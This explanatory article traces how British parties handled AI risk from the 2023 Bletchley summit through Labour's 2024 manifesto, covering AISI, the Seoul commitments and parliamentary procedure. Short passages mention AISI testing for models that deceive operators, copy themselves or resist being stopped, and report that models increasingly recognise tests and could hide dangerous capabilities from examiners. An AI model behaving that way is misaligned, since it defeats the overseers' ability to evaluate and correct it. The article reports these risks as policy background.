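# AI risk in British party politics, from the 2023 Bletchley summit to the Burnham government

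## The parties, the institutions and the risks in dispute

The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of British party politics in 2023, when the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on them at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Sunak and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have all called advanced AI a serious danger. By December 2026 none of the three had passed a law regulating the companies that build the most powerful models, and Labour had not introduced the one it promised in 2024. Ministers of both parties have relied on companies voluntarily letting a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), examine their models.

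### Three kinds of risk under one name

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. Few companies can afford to compete at that level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and gives governments a common account of the evidence.

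British politicians use the phrase "AI risk" for different things. Some mean harms that people already suffer or expect soon: deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), biased decisions by automated systems, and lost jobs. Bengio and colleagues find that fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. They report no effect so far on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs in future.

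Misuse is a different worry, in which a person with bad intentions uses a capable model as a tool. The discussion is mostly about breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. It is hard to assess how much the practical difficulties of laboratory work would still hold a novice back.

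Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which could happen without anyone intending harm. The people who worry most about it have in mind superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, and the worst outcome they describe is human extinction. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ones, including the ability to work autonomously. Much of the case for concern rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument, since loss of control has not happened. Experts' estimates of its likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

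These categories overlap. A deepfake used for fraud is both a present harm and a misuse, and Bengio and colleagues class it as malicious use. They omit bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition, having covered them the year before. The distinction still matters for law. A ban on intimate deepfakes can punish whoever makes or shares the image without affecting how frontier models are trained, whereas a law against loss of control would have to apply to the developer, probably before the model is on sale. A party can therefore take a hard line on one kind of risk and have no proposals on another, while its leaders talk about "AI safety" throughout.

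There is also a disagreement about timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Politicians who legislate early may entrench rules that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may act only after the harm has occurred. The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control, where the possible damage is greatest and direct evidence is scarcest.

### Three prime ministers

In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. Michelle Donelan ran it until the general election of 4 July 2024, apart from a few months in 2023 when Chloe Smith covered her leave. The election ended Sunak's government and 14 years of Conservative or Conservative-led rule.

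Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024 and appointed Peter Kyle technology secretary. Kyle had shadowed the post since September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. Liz Kendall replaced him on 5 September 2025.

Starmer fell after local-election results that The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026) called disastrous. Burnham had been mayor of Greater Manchester since 2017. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, he returned to Parliament in June 2026, became Labour leader on 16 July and took office as prime minister on 20 July. He became prime minister without a general election, as the leader of a majority party can. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation* reports that he does not intend to call an early election and has committed to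 governing on Labour's existing manifesto. He has therefore formally inherited Labour's 2024 promises on AI.

Burnham abolished DSIT on the day he took office. Kanishka Narayan, who had been AI minister under Starmer, kept responsibility for AI and gained the right to attend cabinet. Narayan now works across the Cabinet Office, under Louise Haigh, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds.

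### The parties after the 2024 election

The House of Commons, the elected chamber, has 650 members of Parliament (MPs). Except for Plaid Cymru's, the vote shares below are for Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. These shares and most of the seat totals come from UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. Plaid Cymru's figures come from IFES's *Election for British House of Commons*, whose percentages cover the whole United Kingdom. The economic positions follow *Policy Landscape 2026* (Boileau, Brewer and colleagues, 2026).

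| Party | Seats | Vote share | General politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 35.4% | Centre-left; growth through planning reform, infrastructure, clean energy and industrial strategy |
| Conservative | 121 | 24.9% | Centre-right; lower taxes, deregulation, tighter immigration |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 12.8% | Liberal centre; closer economic ties with the European Union |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 2.6% | Centre-left; Scottish independence |
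| Reform UK | 5 | 15.0% | Populist right; lower taxes, deregulation, tighter immigration |
| Green | 4 | 6.7% | Left; environmental protection, more public investment, wealth taxes |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 0.7% | Centre-left; Welsh independence |

Northern Irish parties, independents and the Speaker hold the remaining seats. Full Fact's *The 2024 general election* explains that some news organisations gave Labour 412 seats because they included the Speaker, a former Labour MP, in its total.

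Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats on little more than a third of the vote, which Boileau and colleagues call the most disproportionate result in the country's history. Reform UK fared worst, winning more votes than the Liberal Democrats but 67 fewer seats. Speeches and votes in the Commons are therefore a poor guide to how many voters support each party. Labour's majority is also large enough that, if its MPs vote together, no combination of opposition parties can pass an AI law the government opposes or stop one it wants.

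### What it takes to change the law

A government bill is a proposed law that a minister introduces. It passes through five stages in the Commons and five in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, before the monarch gives formal assent. MPs debate the bill's principle at second reading, then a committee examines the text clause by clause. Governments with a majority very rarely lose. The Commons last rejected a government bill at second reading in 1986, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. Members of the Lords, known as peers, can delay and amend bills, but by convention they do not block a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto commitment.

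The harder step comes earlier, when ministers decide whether to bring a bill at all. They announce their plans in the King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out at the start of each session of Parliament. Bills listed in the speech do not always become law. Of the 40 in Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, 21 had become law by January 2026 and seven more were going through Parliament, according to LabourList's *How much progress has Labour made on its King's Speech commitments?* (2026), which leaves 12 that were neither.

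MPs and peers outside the government can try to amend a bill that is already before Parliament. Without an AI bill, campaigners who want an AI law must find another bill to which their proposal is relevant. Amendments from outside the government rarely seem to succeed. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues traced 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills from 2005 to 2012. Parliament agreed to 95% of those that ministers proposed. It agreed to 125 of the 3,475 proposed by everyone else but later reversed 99 of them, so 26 survived, fewer than 1%.

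Those figures understate the effect of amendments. Members often table one to get an explanation from a minister, then withdraw it. In other cases, the minister promises to reconsider and returns with a government version, which is recorded as the government's own. Russell and colleagues linked amendments with similar effect across the stages of each bill and found that 60% of the government amendments with policy substance followed pressure from other members. A withdrawn amendment on AI may therefore have achieved something, but one has to check what ministers did next to know.

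A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* reports that more than 2,500 went before Parliament between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law. Most of the successes came from the 20 MPs who win a lottery at the start of each session, which gives their bills priority for debating time in the Commons. The Commons gives these bills only 13 Fridays a session, about 65 hours. Opponents can talk until the sitting ends, and supporters need 100 MPs present and voting to end the debate, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. The government can also block a bill that requires public spending by declining to move the motion that authorises the spending. Four private members' bills introduced in the Commons became law between the start of the session in July 2024 and January 2026, according to a minister's list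 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026).

A Ten Minute Rule bill is a type of private member's bill. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes such bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". An MP gets ten minutes to argue for a new law, on a Tuesday or Wednesday when the chamber and the press gallery are likely to be busy, and one opponent may reply for about as long. If the House lets the bill in, it waits for debating time on a Friday, behind the bills chosen by ballot. Five Ten Minute Rule bills became law between 2010 and 2024.

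Private members' bills can still matter. In 1967 they legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales. In 2018 a single Conservative MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a bill against "upskirting", the taking of photographs under people's clothing, and the government responded by introducing its own legislation. Such pressure works if ministers already partly agree or find the embarrassment too great. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) gives the general rule that such a bill has no realistic chance without government support.

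Select committees are even further from making law, because they can only recommend changes. Each is a cross-party group of MPs or peers, none of them ministers, that takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report. The government has undertaken to respond within 60 days but often takes longer, and it may reject the recommendations, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. A study of seven committees between 1997 and 2010, summarised by the Nuffield Foundation, found that ministers accepted about 40% of recommendations. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded. Private members' bills generally succeed less often, but the comparison overstates committees' influence, because many of their recommendations ask only for small changes or for the government to continue its existing policy.

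### Expertise at home, developers abroad

Britain has more influence on AI safety than the size of its AI industry would suggest. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) say the country has some of the world's deepest AI expertise. They give most of the credit to AISI, whose staff test powerful models before release and help run the international report that Bengio chairs. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models from the American developer Anthropic. An industry that checks and certifies AI systems has grown up around the institute and employs more than 12,500 people.

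American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. Google DeepMind was founded in London and is still based there, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but could not by itself stop a company from training one in California or Hangzhou.

This dependence supports two opposite arguments about legislation. A minister who fears losing access to the best models, or to early testing of them, has a reason to keep the companies' goodwill by not imposing duties on them. The argument for legislation is that companies could withdraw access that depends only on their goodwill. The United States could also cut off access, and Boileau and colleagues point out that it has already shown itself willing to withhold frontier technology from allies. Early access is also less useful than it was. Bengio and colleagues report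 that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so examiners could miss a dangerous capability even in a model they have been allowed to see.

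## Sunak's turn to frontier safety and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a plan for AI with little on frontier models and even less on catastrophic risk. Britain's early access to frontier models dates from that June, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised it to Sunak. By November he was hosting a summit on the risks of these models. He opposed an early AI law throughout, although by February 2024 his ministers accepted that Britain would eventually need one.

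### The white paper of March 2023

Donelan presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. She wrote that the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first, because acting too early could burden businesses. Instead, existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to challenge a decision and obtain redress. For example, the equality and data-protection regulators might issue joint guidance for recruitment firms that used software to shortlist applicants. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to later give regulators a duty to take account of them, but said they might not do so if the scheme worked without one.

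Under this plan, regulators would oversee particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. The approach suits harms that arise in a recognisable setting, such as a clinic or a bank. It is less suited to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that danger comes from the model's general abilities and falls to no particular regulator. Ministers saw part of this problem and planned a central team to watch for risks that fell between regulators. The description of that team's work briefly mentions existential risk from AI as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. Ministers also declined to put more legal responsibility on the developers of large general-purpose models, arguing that too much would hamper innovation.

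### How the taskforce changed purpose

In April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* emphasises national capability and economic growth. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety mattered mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

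Sunak's tone changed after he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Their joint statement, which the government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That week the Daily Mail's *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI* reported that Sunak already considered the white paper out of date, and that his MPs were pressing him to host an annual summit. At the end of the month hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Verdict, a technology news site, called Sunak's change of position a "hasty reversal".

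Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. He also now described the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, and said it was more than any other government was spending.

The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In September ministers renamed the body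 the Frontier AI Taskforce. The advisers they listed in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Centre, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce still had some responsibility for finding public-sector uses of AI, but adoption was no longer its main job.

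### Sunak's case against an early law

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger at the Royal Society on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). His government published its analysis of the risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He spoke of AI making it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, of terrorism and fraud, and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", of humanity losing control of a superintelligence. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this last risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious if it did happen, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it.

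He then argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The Commons science committee had already called for legislation, but Sunak argued against legislating yet. He said Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he gave the same two reasons when asked about regulation at the event. The government would instead start by building up its own expertise through a new AI Safety Institute.

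The argument that ministers did not yet understand AI well enough to legislate is strong against detailed technical rules, because in 2023 nobody could have specified in law which test results made a model too dangerous to sell. It is weaker against a law requiring developers to let government experts examine their models. Parliament could have passed that without knowing what the experts would find, and it might have helped ministers learn faster. Sunak's best answer would have been that the companies were already cooperating and the government did not yet have enough examiners to use a legal right of access. Labour promised in 2024 to put testing on a statutory basis.

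### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, including ministers, company heads, academics and civil society representatives. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of safety research, and develop national policies in response, which they accepted might differ. They said developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about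 their plans. No country committed to passing a law or to testing or restricting a model.

In the declaration, the United States and China agreed on a common description of the risks from AI. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an idea Sunak had modelled on the UN's climate panel.

China's invitation had been contentious. Sunak acknowledged in October that some people wanted China excluded. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said others had predicted that no agreement with it was possible, and declared both groups wrong. He argued that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. China's signature on the summit's general warning about AI showed that agreement was possible, but the arrangements for the following day were more cautious about including it. That day's session covered testing models for risks, including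 threats to national security, and Sunak described the participating governments as "like-minded". The UK government's statement from the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China among them, and China had no part in the plan for testing models.

Ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies took part in the testing plan. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and they agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Governments would invest in testing expertise, work towards common methods, and share results when it was safe to do so.

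Sunak called this a landmark agreement to test new models before release, but in the published text the participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, which should take place before and after deployment. They did not specify how much access testers would get or what would happen if a test revealed something dangerous. Each government's role in securing outside evaluation applied mainly to models developed in its own country. Britain has few frontier developers, so the companies' separate agreement to deepen the access they had promised in June was more useful to it.

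The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants thought the voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". It also records a suggestion that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The summit left these ideas for later meetings in South Korea and France.

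### An institute without powers

The government launched AISI on the summit's second day, making the taskforce's safety team a permanent body. Policy staff in DSIT took over the taskforce's other work, on public-sector uses and national capability (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI's staff would test advanced systems, research safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

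They planned to begin with four kinds of test. The first would cover abilities that could help a criminal or terrorist, for instance in hacking or biology. The second would cover effects on society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy. In the third, examiners would try to break through the safeguards developers build into their models. The fourth would cover loss of control, including signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to stop it.

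The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was not a regulator, and companies still decided whether to release their models. It would not certify any system as safe, because the available methods were not good enough to show that one was. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would talk to the developer about reducing the risk. After almost eight months of work, including its time as the taskforce, AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before deployment, according to its third progress report.

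### Conditions for a law, and the promises at Seoul

On 6 February 2024 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on its white paper. It kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, but conceded that this approach might not work for the most capable general-purpose models. These models can be used in almost any sector, so they do not fit within one regulator's remit. Regulators also struggle to enforce existing rules against developers, and the organisations that buy a model may be unable to find or fix its faults. The government added that companies were competing intensely and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

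Ministers concluded that every country would eventually have to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured". Any British duties would apply to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. They suggested identifying these developers by a combination of the computing power used to train a model and its scores on tests of risky abilities, with thresholds that would change as the technology advanced. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks in a prescribed way or meet corporate governance standards. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) reported this as the government's first recognition that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

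There was no date, and the conditions for acting were demanding. Before legislating, ministers would have to decide that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and a targeted remedy was available;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

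Each of these is reasonable on its own, but together they meant that anyone who wanted a law had to convince ministers it was needed. Ministers named no event or test result that would settle the matter.

Companies promised more at the next summit, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its models and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The companies had until the French summit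 in early 2025 to publish their thresholds.

Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let others examine their models, and at Seoul they accepted, at least on paper, that there were models they should not build. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed to work with governments and others to define the thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company wrote its own framework. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported Sunak as saying that the commitments would ensure the world's leading AI companies provided "transparency and accountability". "Transparency" was the more accurate word, since outsiders could compare a company's conduct with its published framework but could not enforce it. Sunak called the general election the following day, and the Conservatives left office in July without having legislated.

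### Why Sunak turned to the subject

Sunak says the warnings persuaded him. The timing fits, because his position changed in the weeks when he met the laboratory heads and the extinction statement appeared. If the Daily Mail was right that he considered the white paper out of date within two months, he doubted the policy itself and not only its presentation. The subject did not win him easy support on the right either. After his October speech, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023), in the conservative Spectator, suggested that "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname. Still, a prime minister's speeches are weak evidence of his private beliefs, and sincere alarm does not explain why he preferred a summit to a law.

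National standing is a better documented motive. Sunak told the London Tech Week audience that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre in the style of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Brexit gave these ambitions some urgency. The EU was completing its AI Act without Britain, and companies might find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to take advantage of lighter British ones. The New Statesman also reported that Britain had asked Washington for something like the EU's trade and technology council with the United States, without success. Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* reported that Sunak faced questions in Washington in June about why America would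 listen to a "mid-sized" country.

A summit on frontier safety offered Britain a leading role that did not depend on the size of its market. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) doubted that other countries would want to follow that model. Sunak was expected to present British regulation as less draconian than the EU's and stricter than anything in the United States, but Sanchez-Graells thought the white paper's principles were hardly stringent. The global regulator was not created, but the summit series and AISI were, and neither of these required other countries to adopt British rules.

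Advisers are a third possible influence. Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious science, began advising on the taskforce in April. He later became Sunak's representative for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Hogarth, Bengio and Christiano added expertise in frontier AI and its dangers. But Clifford was already advising when the taskforce's announced purpose was still adoption, and the other three received their posts after Sunak had announced the summit. Their appointments therefore explain the later direction of the work better than the original decision. The company heads who met Sunak in May are more likely to have influenced that decision.

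The evidence that Sunak was motivated by his legacy comes mostly from his rhetoric. He ended the summit by speaking of "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity", and in June he had imagined researchers in 200 years' time admiring his government's foresight. Leaders often talk this way at major events. The desire for a legacy may have made the subject more attractive to him, but it cannot be separated from the wish to raise Britain's standing.

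Sunak could act on all these motives more easily because the policy demanded little of business. As long as testing was voluntary, he could warn about extinction and remain a Conservative who disliked regulation. He argued that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs and investment, much as Donelan had argued in March that public trust would speed up adoption.

### Present harms and missed opportunities

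Critics disagreed about what Sunak was neglecting. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* said he focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on the harm AI was already doing. At Bletchley, some participants suggested that AI's wider effects on society could pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Gill and Shepley (2023) argued in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* that ministers should prioritise domestic preparation for AI as well as international risk.

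The government replied that it could deal with both kinds of risk. The declaration mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, AISI would test for effects on society, and the official summit summary recorded the view that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones. These points were accurate, but four of the summit's five objectives concerned frontier safety. Someone harmed by an automated decision still had to rely on existing law and on regulators applying principles with no legal force.

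In their February 2024 response, ministers gave an example of how that could fail. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool built on another company's foundation model, which has learned from biased employment records, and the tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. The firm can usually be held responsible under equality law, but the law is harder to apply to the model's developer, which is better placed to correct the fault. A law on developers might therefore have helped with some present harms as well as future ones. The dispute over which risks deserved attention tended to obscure this common interest.

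The Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the government's approach on 2 February 2024 in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Large language models are the text-based systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found that the government was taking too narrow a view of AI safety. Like the earlier critics, it wanted ministers to do more about near-term security and social risks. But it also wanted them to promote the technology's opportunities, and warned that Britain could otherwise lose influence and come to depend on foreign companies. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, said in a statement quoted in Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* that Britain must not miss a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable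 risks".

The committee also described a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape policy in their own interests. Sunak's approach was open to that criticism because his government depended on developers for access to models and had worked closely with their chief executives. These ties did not make capture inevitable, since Hogarth had to sell his relevant holdings and AISI was meant to give officials knowledge that did not come from the companies.

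The February white paper response came four days after the Lords report, too soon to be a considered answer to it. Ministers announced more than £100 million for AI research and regulators, including £80 million for nine research hubs and £10 million to improve regulators' expertise, and continued the frontier work. Sunak had never claimed that loss of control was likely. He and Stowell, a peer in his own Conservative Party, disagreed over how much effort a government should devote to an improbable disaster.

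## What the parties promised on AI at the 2024 election

The main parties published their manifestos between 10 and 19 June 2024, within a month of the Seoul summit. All except Reform UK and Plaid Cymru made promises about AI. Only Labour promised, in half a sentence of its manifesto, binding rules specifically for the companies building the most powerful models.

### From Kyle's promise to Labour's manifesto

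In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, promised that a Labour government would make companies' voluntary sharing of test results a legal duty. The same month, Sunak's ministers set out their conditions for an eventual law.

The law firm Osborne Clarke described Labour's position more fully before the election in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* Labour would put the major companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing and require frontier developers to release their safety data. It planned to make sure that companies kept to the existing codes, without disrupting them. On this account, Labour meant to give Sunak's system legal force rather than design a new one.

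Labour's manifesto was vaguer. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It did not mention test results or safety data, or name AISI. The word "binding" ruled out relying on companies' consent, and Labour attached none of the Conservatives' conditions, but it gave no date.

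The pledge comes in the manifesto's chapter on economic growth, under the heading "Driving innovation". Just before the pledge, Labour promised to support the AI sector through its industrial strategy and to remove planning barriers to new data centres. It also promised a National Data Library, which would bring together existing research programmes and help improve public services. A new Regulatory Innovation Office would help regulators update their rules and approve new products faster.

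Limiting the law to a handful of developers made these promises easier to combine, because it would not have applied to most British AI businesses, which use or adapt models built by others. But it would also have missed most of the firms whose software might discriminate against job applicants. Labour's pledge was therefore aimed at the dangers of the most capable models, while the deepfake ban separately addressed a harm that people were already suffering.

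### Which companies, what duties and which enforcer

Labour did not say which companies it meant by "handful", as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), published the same day as the manifesto. Ten companies had joined the testing plan at Bletchley and sixteen had signed the Seoul commitments, and either number is large for a handful.

A law would need a test for deciding which developers it covered. The Conservatives had suggested combining the computing power used to train a model with the model's scores on dangerous abilities. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but any threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same hardware. Scores measure the danger more directly, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Labour did not choose either measure or say how it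 would treat foreign developers, who made up most of those likely to be covered.

Labour was equally unclear about what the law would require companies to do. A law based on Kyle's promise would give the government the results of companies' tests, but would not by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If Labour also gave legal force to the Seoul commitments, a company would break the law by releasing a model whose risks exceeded a threshold the company had set itself. A stricter law could make developers submit models to AISI before release, or let a regulator keep a model off the market. All of these would be "binding regulation". In its *Manifesto Review* (2024), the research organisation Autonomy found it unclear how Labour intended the regulation to work, and thought this was perhaps the most consequential gap in the party's AI promises.

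Labour's proposed binding rules had no obvious enforcer. AISI had no legal powers, and frontier models did not fit within any existing regulator's remit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya linked the rules to the proposed Regulatory Innovation Office, but Osborne Clarke thought it was not yet clear whether the office would even coordinate the existing patchwork of AI regulation. The manifesto supports Osborne Clarke's caution, because it said the office's job was to help regulators, not police companies.

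The pledge left gaps, so ministers would have to decide what it meant before they could introduce a bill. Its wording was loose enough that a light reporting duty could have counted as keeping it. Manifestos seldom contain the detail of a bill, and a party in opposition has few officials to draft one.

### What the other parties offered

*The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and said Britain was "already leading global work on AI safety". The party's main AI promise was to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly to support research into safe and responsible use. It also promised to double digital and AI expertise in the civil service. The manifesto did not repeat Conservative ministers' view that frontier developers would eventually need legal duties.

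The Liberal Democrats proposed a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" for AI, in a passage that also appears in their *Scottish Manifesto*. The framework would cover AI wherever people used it, from hospitals to banks. It was meant to encourage innovation, make public bodies accountable for the systems they used, and ensure that AI was unbiased and respected privacy. The party also wanted Britain to join the Trade and Technology Council, in which the United States and the European Union discuss technology policy, and to agree international standards for testing and auditing AI. These standards could have affected frontier developers, but the party proposed no duties specifically for them. The party has since called for a single AI regulator with a statutory code, in *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence*.

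The Green Party wanted "a precautionary regulatory approach to the harms and risk of AI". A precautionary regulator acts before there is proof of harm, whereas Sunak had argued for understanding the technology before regulating it. Taken literally, the Greens' principle could have led to stricter law than any other party's proposals, perhaps requiring developers to prove a model safe before selling it. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested something similar. But the Greens did not say which companies they would regulate or what those companies would have to do. They were more specific about aligning Britain with its European neighbours and with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. They also promised to protect the intellectual property of artists, writers and musicians, and defend workers' interests when AI changed their jobs.

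Reform UK's *Our Contract with You* did not mention AI. It promised a British Bill of Rights that would protect people's data and limit surveillance of the public. It also promised to scrap thousands of laws that the party thought held businesses back, including more than 6,700 inherited from the EU. These promises suggest the party would be wary of both AI surveillance and AI regulation, though in 2024 it had not applied either principle to AI.

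*If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a comparison by the political scientist Jason Tucker (2024), describes the smaller parties' positions. The Scottish National Party (SNP) promised investment in AI research and open, ethical and transparent use of AI in the public sector. Plaid Cymru made no AI pledge. Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party opposed letting developers collect literature and works of art as data, and wanted stronger regulation to stop AI from undermining democracy.

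The table covers only what each party promised about AI itself. It draws on the manifestos, and on Tucker's comparison for the SNP, Plaid Cymru, health care and the Conservatives' position on the creative industries.

| Party | Binding rules for frontier developers | Testing bodies | Growth and public services | Rights and bias | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Yes, for a "handful of companies" | No pledge | Support for the AI sector and data centres; National Data Library; AI to help identify cancer | Ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | No pledge |
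| Conservative | No pledge | No pledge | Over £1.5 billion for computing; AI in health care; more AI expertise in the civil service | No specific pledge; research into responsible use | Concern to protect the creative industries |
| Liberal Democrat | No specific pledge; a framework covering all sectors | No new body; international standards for testing and audit | Innovation, with certainty for users, developers and investors | Unbiased and transparent AI; accountability in the public sector | No pledge |
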